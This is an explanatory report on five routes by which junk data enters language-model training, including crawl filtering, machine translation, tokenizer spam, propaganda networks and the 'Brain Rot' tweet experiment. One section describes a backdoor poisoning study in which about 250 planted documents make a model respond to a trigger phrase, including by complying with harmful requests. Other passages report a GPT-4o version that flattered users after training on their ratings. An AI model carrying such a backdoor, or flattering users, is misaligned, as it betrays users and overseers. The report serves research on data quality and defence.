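# Five routes by which junk data enters the training of language models

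## What is junk data, and where can it enter training?

Junk data is training data that makes a language model worse. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of existing text. Developers download much of that text from the public web and have other models write some of it. They also use what their users type and how those users rate the answers. There is far too much data for anyone to read before training, so spam, errors, the output of earlier models and ratings that reward flattery can all slip in.

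### The stages of training

Most developers build a model in roughly the same order. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, lists the stages as data acquisition, pretraining, fine-tuning and preference tuning, and notes that companies seldom publish every part of the process. The Allen Institute for AI published the full process for Olmo 3, a family of models released with their training data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in enough detail to follow the data from start to finish.

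Building the training data starts with a web crawl, a bulk download of public pages. The Olmo team took 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, the largest open crawl, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. The team then used simple rules to remove sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. This removed 84.6% of the documents. Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, cut the rest from about 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

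The team then filtered the pages for quality by training a small classifier to score each one. The examples of good text included plain-language explanations and conversations with chatbots, and the examples of bad text were a sample of general web pages. The score determined how often a page would appear in training. The lowest-scoring pages could be left out and the best could appear up to seven times, so a bad page that fools the classifier may be repeated.

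Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76.1% of them, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9% and Wikipedia only 0.04%. The team followed this with "midtraining", a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. More than half of these tokens, about 57.5 billion, came from sources that the team labels synthetic, meaning that a model generated or rewrote the text for training.

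These stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on about 2.3 million of them. Many of the chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, but other models wrote the answers. Training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher") is called distillation. After SFT, Olmo 3's reasoning model went through preference tuning, which shifts a model towards the better of two answers to the same prompt.

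In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward signal. For Olmo 3, programs scored answers by checking a mathematical result or running code, and another model scored answers where no such check existed.

OpenAI's commercial pipeline has the same outline. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then runs RL with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Before release, it tests a candidate model on a small number of users and tracks their ratings and usage. In April 2025 it also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users' reactions to a released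 model can therefore be used in further training. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that what users contribute may also join the ordinary training data of later models.

### Why the author of a text does not settle the matter

Some machine-written text is useful for training, and spam is junk even when a person wrote it. The Olmo 3 team usually tested a candidate dataset by training a model briefly on five billion tokens of it mixed with five billion tokens of web text, then comparing the result with a model given only web text. One candidate consisted of mathematical web pages that another model, Qwen3, had rewritten. In a short run of this type, it raised scores by 18.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 27.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with the same model before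 the run. But when the team tried five synthetic subsets of a dataset called Nemotron, it kept only one, because the other four did worse than natural text.

Because junk is defined by its effect, the same text can be junk in one place and useful in another. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by a large Qwen3 model "outright hurts" their own model. They then paired answers from the same Qwen3 model with worse answers from a much smaller one, and preference tuning on these pairs improved their model. Whether data makes a model worse also depends on what the model is for. A model midtrained on a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics, against 27.5 for one trained on a mix that leaned towards question answering, but it scored lower on multiple-choice questions outside science, 69.6 to 78.1.

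Nobody can retrain a large model once for every page to measure each page's effect, so researchers measure the effect of whole datasets, usually billions of tokens at a time, and judge single pages by how they look. Every filter therefore relies on a guess that pages that look bad have bad effects on the model.

Developers usually use "data contamination" to mean that test questions have leaked into the training data, as Burden and colleagues note, rather than that the data contains junk. The leak distorts measurement because a model trained on the test questions scores higher than it should. When the Olmo team writes of "decontamination", it means searching the training text for passages that match benchmark questions and deleting them, which would leave a page of spam untouched. Burden and colleagues also use "contaminated" to describe a web full of AI-written text, so readers need to check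 which meaning applies each time the word appears.

### Five routes and their borders

Web pollution is bad text collected in a web crawl. The developer chose to use the crawl but did not select the individual pages. The bad text may have been written by a person, a script or a language model.

Reingested output is text that a model wrote for some other purpose, such as a cover letter or a product description, and that later ends up in a training set. Much of it also arrives through the crawl, so an AI-written spam page counts as both pollution and reingestion. The distinction is still useful because pollution is mainly a problem of what the filters let through, while reingestion also raises the question of what a new model picks up from an old one, even when the text is of good quality.

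Unlike reingested output, synthetic data is generated specifically for training. A developer picks the model, writes the prompts and decides to include the result. It causes problems when the text contains mistakes, or habits of the teacher model that the student wasn't meant to learn. The Olmo team, for instance, filtered out mentions of other AI developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values from its fine-tuning data, since several of its teachers were Chinese models.

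Recursive training is a repeated process more than a source of data. Each generation of models supplies training data for the next, so a single round of distillation does not qualify. The data may be synthetic or reingested. Unlike the other routes, this one lets errors build up over the generations. The feared result is model collapse, a progressive loss of accuracy or variety.

Feedback bias enters training through judgements about text. If users or paid raters systematically prefer answers that agree with them, RL will push the model towards agreement, even if the crawl and the example answers were clean. Chat logs can supply both feedback, such as a thumbs-up, and reingested output, if the chatbot's replies are included as text in a later training set.

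| Route | Stage where it enters | Who produced the junk | Did anyone choose to include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pollution | Pretraining, through the crawl | People, scripts or models | The crawl, yes; the page, no |
| Reingested output | Mostly pretraining; also fine-tuning, through chat logs | A model, working for a user | Usually not |
| Flawed synthetic data | Midtraining, SFT and preference tuning; sometimes pretraining | A model, working for a developer | Yes, though not the flaws |
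| Recursive training | Any stage, over several generations | A succession of models | Sometimes |
| Feedback bias | RL and preference tuning | Users, raters, or models that stand in for them | The signal, yes; its bias, no |

One text can enter training by several of these routes. In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot how often to water her jade plant. The chatbot replies in a friendly tone that twice a week is best, which is far too often for a succulent. She likes the answer and clicks thumbs-up. If the developer uses such clicks as a reward signal, hers slightly pushes the next model toward the same mistake, even before the text leaves the chat window.

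She then pastes the answer into a gardening forum, and a crawler downloads the page. Filters like Olmo 3's would have little reason to remove it, since it is in English, of normal length, free of spam phrases and on no blocklist. Two other sites have copied it under their own headers, so deduplication keeps one version. The quality classifier was trained on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so it may well give the page a high score. If it does, the answer is reingested through the crawl, and the page enters the pretraining mix several times.

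Later the developer has a model turn forum threads into multiple-choice questions, as the Olmo team did with posts and comments from academic sections of Reddit. One question gives "twice a week" as the correct answer, so the error is now in deliberately generated synthetic data. A model trained on the question repeats the advice to another user, who posts it, and the cycle starts again.

One bad tip among trillions of tokens would have almost no effect, and the page could have been dropped at any step. Double counting is the bigger problem, because a survey of crawled pages, an audit of synthetic data and a study of user ratings could each include the same mistake. The estimates for the five routes therefore can't simply be added together.

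### What outsiders can know, and how

Other models besides Olmo 3 have open pipelines. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, accompanies a release of model versions, data mixtures and code from every major stage. Such models are a good guide to which steps exist, but a weaker guide to the proportions inside commercial systems, whose developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies at about 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 a year earlier, though its questions and list of companies had changed in between. Training data was among the subjects the companies were most secretive about.

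Developers often release a model for download without fully documenting its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 criteria about pretraining. Those that offered little beyond the downloadable model met 5.19 criteria on average, compared with 16.07 for the fully open ones. Disclosure doesn't reliably improve with time either. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta named the data sources and gave their proportions for its first Llama model, but not for its successors. Even when a source is named, it can be unclear which documents were used, since "Common Crawl" could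 mean the 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo team started with or the small part that it kept.

Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. The summary shows that web text, synthetic data and user data all enter training, but not how much of this data is junk. Orr adds that outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI choose their pages. The European Union also requires a summary. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after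 its enforcement powers took effect.

Because so much is hidden, the kind of evidence behind a claim about junk data matters. Some evidence comes from incidents in which a released model misbehaves and someone traces the fault to its training, as when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. An incident proves that there is a problem in a product people use. The cause is harder to identify, because developers tend to change several things at once and have no unchanged model for comparison.

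Researchers can make that comparison in experiments by training models that differ only in the suspect data, much as the Olmo team did in its short test runs. They can then say with some confidence what effect the data had. However, their models are usually small, and they choose how much junk to include, so the size of an effect may not carry over to a commercial model with its own filters.

The rest is inference from what is known about pipelines. Olmo 3's classifier was trained on chatbot conversations, and the model's crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so it seems likely that some AI-written pages scored well and entered the training data. This reasoning is reasonable, but a single filter that outsiders don't know about could make the conclusion wrong. For closed models, outsiders often have only this kind of inference to rely on.

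## What junk does a web crawl bring in?

Most of Olmo 3's pretraining text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages going back to 2008. The archive holds only a sample of the web, and its main crawl engineer, quoted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), calls the share "very, very small". The crawler follows links and stores what it finds, from encyclopedia entries to casino adverts. Developers must then turn the archive into a training set.

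### From crawl to training set

A crawled page is HTML that mixes the main text with menus, cookie notices, adverts and scripts, which extraction software has to remove. Common Crawl also offers a plain-text version of its pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, which describes a large public dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that this version kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. They trained one small model on it and another on the output of a dedicated extraction tool, and the second model was better. The choice of tool also affects how much good text is kept. In *Nemotron-CC*, which describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran two tools over the same 13 crawl snapshots, and one yielded 28.6% more high-quality text than the other.

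Language identification often comes next. A small classifier estimates the language of each page, and a developer who wants English keeps the pages that score above some threshold for English. About 40% of pages passed this filter for FineWeb, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset made from the other 60%.

The next steps are rules about length, symbols and repetition, then the removal of copies, then a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues published counts for each step of the Olmo 3 pipeline. The table shows these counts as pages per thousand crawled, with some rounding.

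| Reason for removal | Pages removed | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Web address on a blocklist | 9 | 991 |
| Too short or too long | 404 | 587 |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 221 | 366 |
| Heavy repetition within the page | 125 | 241 |
| Little left after deleting menu phrases and lines of numbers | 28 | 213 |
| Not in English | 24 | 189 |
| Too many suspicious sentences, such as ones full of capitals | 36 | 153 |
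| Exact copy of another page | 102 | 51 |
| Near-copy of another page | 12 | 39 |
| Low quality score, or not drawn for the final mix | 27 | 12 |

The order of the steps affects these numbers. The English filter removed only 24 pages in a thousand because it ran late, after the length and symbol rules had presumably caught most of the foreign-language pages. So the table doesn't show how much of the web is spam and how much is merely short.

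In FineWeb, the English pages that passed the basic filtering rules came to 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates reduced this to 20 trillion, and further filtering reduced it to 15 trillion.

Removing copies can leave worse text behind. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 of their snapshots together, starting with the newest. This deleted about 90% of the text in a snapshot from 2013. They then trained one model on the surviving 10% and another on the deleted text (minus its own internal copies), and the deleted text gave the better model. The surviving text contained more adverts, keyword lists and broken formatting. Good pages probably stay online for years and turn up in many crawls, while a lot of junk appears only once. Removing copies across all snapshots cuts a good page down to one copy and leaves the one-off junk untouched. For their FineWeb dataset, Penedo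 and colleagues decided to remove copies only within each snapshot. Ettinger and colleagues removed them everywhere, then deliberately repeated the pages with the highest quality scores.

Filtering rules can also discard good text. Su and colleagues found that a conventional set of rules removed 18.1% of the text that a quality classifier rated highly, so they stopped applying the rules to high-scoring pages. This saves good text, but a junk page that the classifier wrongly rates highly now goes through one fewer check.

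Developers disagree most about how strict the quality classifier should be. For a subset called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), by contrast, removes only about 3% of the English text. Su and colleagues sorted their pages into five tiers and had a language model rewrite the lowest tier, 9% of the tokens, in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting cleans up noise and bad formatting, but it may preserve false claims in better prose.

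Junk that one team's filter misses can also reach models whose developers never handled the raw crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* (November 2026), a report on a model for phones and other small devices, describes a training set that draws on Olmo 3's web data, FineWeb-Edu and another dataset cut from Common Crawl. The developers kept each source's existing filters and trained no quality classifier, although they selected text by its estimated effect on the model's abilities. Removing duplicates cut 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because the Common Crawl datasets overlapped.

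None of these steps checks whether a page's claims are true. The cases below were discovered because they left visible traces. AI-written pages are harder to count, and a later section covers them.

### A scanning error that became a term

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase. Gizmodo, drawing on reporting by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, says it likely came from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. Software seems to have read straight across the paper's two columns, joining two unrelated lines. ZME Science adds that the phrase arose a second time in a different context. By early 2025, scientists had noticed it in newly published papers.

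In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to AI training data and called it a "digital fossil". Witzenberger says in Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* that models older than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, do not produce the phrase. This timing helped the researchers conclude that it probably got in through Common Crawl. Claude 3.5, from a different company, also produced the phrase, which would fit a shared source. The Common Crawl explanation is still an inference, since OpenAI has never released GPT-3's training set.

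GPT-3's developers filtered their crawl with a classifier that Penedo and colleagues describe as trained to favour text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. Such a classifier would give a scientific paper a high score even if it contained one nonsensical phrase.

Extraction has improved since then. Ettinger and colleagues converted Olmo 3's academic PDFs with a purpose-built tool and excluded any document in which the tool failed on more than one page in 250. Better tools should prevent new errors of this kind, but they can't remove the old phrase, which now appears in ordinary text that any extractor will copy correctly. Some of that text comes from articles that explain the mistake, so newer models may learn that the term is nonsense.

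### Machine translation in bulk

Free machine translation has been available online since 1997, and some website owners use it to publish the same article in dozens of languages. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied translated text in 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another, yielding 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

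A sentence that exists in eight or more languages probably isn't the work of a human translator, though one that exists in only two may well be. An automatic estimate of translation quality supported this, averaging 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in at least eight.

The paper's figure of 57.1% is the share of *translated* sentences that existed in three or more languages, so it does not mean that machines had translated 57% of the web. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation at all. The problem is worse in languages with little text online. In the ten smallest languages of the study, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, against 4.0 in the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the whole web in such languages. That is plausible, but they could calculate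 the translated share only for the 54 largest languages. Common Crawl may also find translations more readily than other pages, because websites link to their own translated versions.

The English originals were often poor to begin with. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. "Conversation and opinion" accounted for 22.5% of the sentences that existed in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. The researchers searched the web for 100 of these widely translated opinion sentences and found that most came from shallow articles, such as six tips for new boat owners. Someone had apparently written the articles in English and run them through translation software to earn advertising money.

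An English-only pipeline discards the translations at the language step and leaves the English originals for later filters, but a multilingual pipeline has to deal with the translations themselves. Some of the usual filters may not help. Penedo and colleagues mention an older multilingual dataset that kept only text that a simple model, trained on Wikipedia, could easily predict. In English, at least, the sentences that appeared in the most languages were also the easiest to predict, so such a filter would tend to let them through.

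All of these crawls predate ChatGPT, and translation software has become much better. Newer translations probably contain fewer errors, though they may be more numerous. Thompson and colleagues knew of no later public corpus on which to repeat the count. The old pages are still in use, since *FineWeb2* draws on every Common Crawl snapshot available when it was made.

### Spam in the tokenizer

Before training a model, a developer builds its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The usual method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text the developer used. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers but keeps its training data secret, so the vocabulary is one of the few clues outsiders have to what the data contained.

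After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that many of its longer Chinese tokens were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a panel of six experts labelled every Chinese token of more than two characters. They classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted: 459 came from online gambling, 219 from adult content, and the remaining 95 from video sites, unofficial game servers and other sources. The definition is broad and covers phrases that legitimate sites also use, such as "free video", but gambling and adult content alone make up about 41% of the tokens they labelled.

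Other vocabularies looked much cleaner. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do the labelling, and it found 48 polluted tokens (1.0%) in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models and 17 (0.17%) in DeepSeek's. OpenAI's GPT-4 had none, which the researchers say may mean its training data was cleaner. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens has little room for spam.

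One news page in mC4, a public multilingual dataset, had a normal article in the middle and spam packed in at the top and bottom. A single gambling phrase appeared 67 times on the page. A filter that judges whole pages could easily accept this one.

The spam also visibly affected the models. GPT-4o correctly repeated 54.2% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96.0% of ordinary Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining but largely missing from later stages, so the model never learned to handle them properly. Alternatively, OpenAI may have built the tokenizer from raw text and cleaned the training set afterwards, in which case the vocabulary would make the training data look dirtier than it was.

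The same doubt applies to the paper's boldest estimate, that pages related to one adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. The researchers used a token's position in the vocabulary to estimate how often its phrase occurred. They checked this method on public datasets, but only OpenAI could check the result for GPT-4o. GPT-5 still had the same vocabulary in August 2025. Developers choose a tokenizer before training begins, so traces of old spam remain in its vocabulary for as long as they reuse it.

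### Propaganda and poisoned pages

Some web pages may exist to get their content into language models, unlike scanning errors and casino adverts, which end up there by accident. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

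*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic study of four chatbots in April 2025, found a much lower figure. It put 13 questions to each chatbot several times, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about matters that reliable outlets had not covered, gaps that the study calls "data voids". It also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that had in fact flagged a claim as disinformation. In any case, a chatbot that can search the web may have just looked a claim up, so tests like these reveal little about training data.

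*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 from its English-language site a year later. That is still a tiny share, since each monthly release has about two billion pages. The site publishes a sitemap, a directory of all its articles, which makes them easy for crawlers to collect.

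DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages, because the training data of the large base model available to it, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared. Instead, it gave the model the openings of older articles to see whether it would reproduce the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US-Ukrainian biological weapons labs, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But it reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl had archived many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, without their text, because the pages load it with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

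DFRLab's results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future models. Getting into the crawl was plainly not enough for Doppelgänger, and a model that can complete an RT article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks an ordinary question. Still, the Pravda network has ways around a blocklist. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that cite the network's sites, and developers tend to trust Wikipedia.

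A different kind of attack, called a backdoor, leaves a model behaving normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They tried to plant a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger phrase.

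The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its tokens, but this dilution made no clear difference. In smaller experiments, the team used a trigger to make models switch from English to German, and poisoned fine-tuning data so that the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

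The result is limited to models of up to 13 billion parameters, far below the 405 billion of the Llama model that DFRLab used. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment did not measure how many would survive a real crawl and its filters. Further training on clean text also weakened the language-switching backdoor, though slowly and at varying rates.

The number also doesn't apply to propaganda, although DFRLab cites it in that context. If Pravda's 40,000 pages survived filtering at the average rate in the table above, about 500 would reach training, twice the number in the experiment. But those pages have no secret trigger phrase, and they compete with a lot of other text about the same events, which a trigger phrase does not. "Vegetative electron microscopy" may also have no competing text, which could help explain why such a rare error persisted.

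### Does blocking crawlers make the rest worse?

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit which parts of a site, but obeying it is voluntary. If reliable publishers opt out and unreliable ones don't, crawlers that obey it will collect worse data.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that reputable news sites bar AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. They compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable figure had been 23% in September 2023. By May 2025, about 48% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites barred Common Crawl's own crawler. Some developers obey robots.txt, as Ettinger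 and colleagues did when they collected academic PDFs for Olmo 3.

Sites can also refuse to serve pages to a crawler, whatever their robots.txt files say, and here the gap between reputable and misinformation sites is smaller. However, it depends on the crawler's name. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Blocking also doesn't remove pages that are already in the archive. Olmo 3's snapshots go back to 2013, a decade before most of these blocks, so the missing pages are mainly recent news. Publishers that block crawlers can still sell their articles to developers, and OpenAI's public summary of its training data includes licensed datasets, but developers who rely on free crawls don't get these articles.

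Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data, and news is only one part of a crawl. A direct test would train two models on the same crawl, one with pages from publishers that block crawlers and one without. Counting robots.txt files can't replace that test, but the counts give some reason to worry about coverage of recent events in particular, because many reliable outlets now block crawlers while the Pravda network provides a sitemap for them.

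## Does junk web text harm a model?

Developers discard most of what they crawl because they expect it to make their models worse. Several teams have tested this by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. In the best-known experiment, researchers instead took finished chat models and trained them further on tweets.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

"Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline supposedly caused by too much trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models suffer a similar decline. They took a million public Twitter/X posts written between 2021 and 2023 and defined junk in two ways.

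Under one definition, a post is junk if it has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts, called the control, have more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the other definition, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, sorted posts by content into high quality and junk, such as conspiracy theories, clickbait and showy lifestyle posts. It agreed with human annotators 76% of the time. Each junk and control set contained 1.22 million tokens.

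The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B, all already tuned to follow instructions. Each went through continual pretraining, which is further training on next-token prediction with new text, in this case three passes over the tweets. The models were then instruction-tuned again, using SFT on 5,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset. Without this step, even the control posts caused large drops in performance, partly because the models had become worse at following instructions.

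The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B as the share of popular short posts rises. The reasoning score is accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the model prompted to think step by step. The long-context tasks, from the RULER benchmark, involve finding and combining facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The harm score is GPT-4o's rating of how far the model complies with harmful requests. The last two rows come from a multiple-choice personality test.

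| Llama 3 8B | No tweets | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long-context tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| "Psychopathy" | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| "Narcissism" | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |

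Posts with shallow content did less damage. They lowered reasoning scores from 76.6 to 67.7 and long-context scores from 93.8 to 86.2, and both losses almost disappeared when control text made up a fifth of the mix. The personality results are harder to interpret. Control posts alone raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, which was higher than the score from a mix with 50% junk.

Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. The next table compares 0% with 100% popular short posts for each model.

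| Model | Reasoning | Long-context tasks | Harm score | "Psychopathy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 | 39.7 → 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 | 4.4 → 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 | 0.8 → 2.1 |

Xing and colleagues summarise the results for the four models with an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between the junk and control averages divided by the standard deviation (here, how much the models differ from one another) and corrected for the small number of models. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so the "non-trivial" effects above 0.3 that the paper reports start closer to small than to medium. Differences between the models make g smaller. On the reasoning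 test, all four models scored lower with junk data than with control data, by 7.5 points on average, but scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 25, so g is about 0.3, or slightly less after the correction. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only four models.

### What went wrong in the answers, and whether it could be repaired

After training on popular short posts, Llama got 501 of the 1,172 reasoning questions wrong. GPT-4o-mini sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake and found that 74.8% showed no reasoning (84% by another tally in the paper). The paper calls this "thought-skipping", a category that also includes answers with no plan or an unfinished one. Junk training lowered Llama's score by 14.9 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but by only 4.6 points on the same questions without that prompt. Much of the decline therefore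 seems to come from Llama failing to write out its reasoning, more than from lost knowledge of science.

Short posts may teach a model to write short answers, but this seems to explain only part of the harm. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, the share of wrong answers with no reasoning was only 29.8%. Selecting by popularity alone lowered reasoning scores by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 points for length, although length mattered more for long-context tasks. It isn't clear why popularity should have an effect when the number of likes isn't in the training text. The popular short posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, which the researchers regard only as a possible explanation. Repetition can't be the cause, because the control posts contained more duplicates.

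The researchers then tried to repair the model. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it made more mistakes. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini brought thought-skipping back to roughly the original level after six rounds, though the stronger model was supplying some of the reasoning. Further training helped only partly. The researchers tried up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, a cleaned web dataset. Instruction tuning worked better than training on C4, but the best repaired model was still 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long-context tasks.

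The first version of the paper, from October 2025, concluded that data quality is a causal driver of declining ability in language models. The third version, from October 2026, is subtitled "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X" and concludes that the social effects of data "could be" such a driver in continual pretraining. It limits its findings to Twitter/X and the models tested. The headline result, the gap between the control and junk scores for reasoning, also narrowed from 17.7 points to 14.9, because the control score fell from 74.9 to 72.1 while the junk score stayed at 57.2.

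### How far the result carries to production

The control posts are unusual, since only 1.3% of the collected posts are longer than 100 tokens, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on randomly chosen tweets. Its long-context score was 76.4, compared with 89.7 after training on the control posts and 71.0 after training on the junk posts, so most of that gap comes from tweets in general and not from the viral ones. On reasoning, Llama scored 66.8 after training on random tweets, almost the same as the 66.6 it scored after training on clean web text from C4. Some of the lost reasoning therefore comes from retraining a finished model on almost any text. Llama scored lower still, at 57.2, after training on popular short posts.

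So few tweets could do so much damage in this experiment because they came late and undiluted. In a production pipeline, the junk comes first, heavily diluted, and extensive fine-tuning follows. Olmo 3's pretraining data was nearly five million times larger than this experiment's junk set. The size of the training steps also mattered. With steps a tenth as large, the gap between junk and control on long-context tasks shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. With steps ten times larger, even the control posts brought the score down to 40.3.

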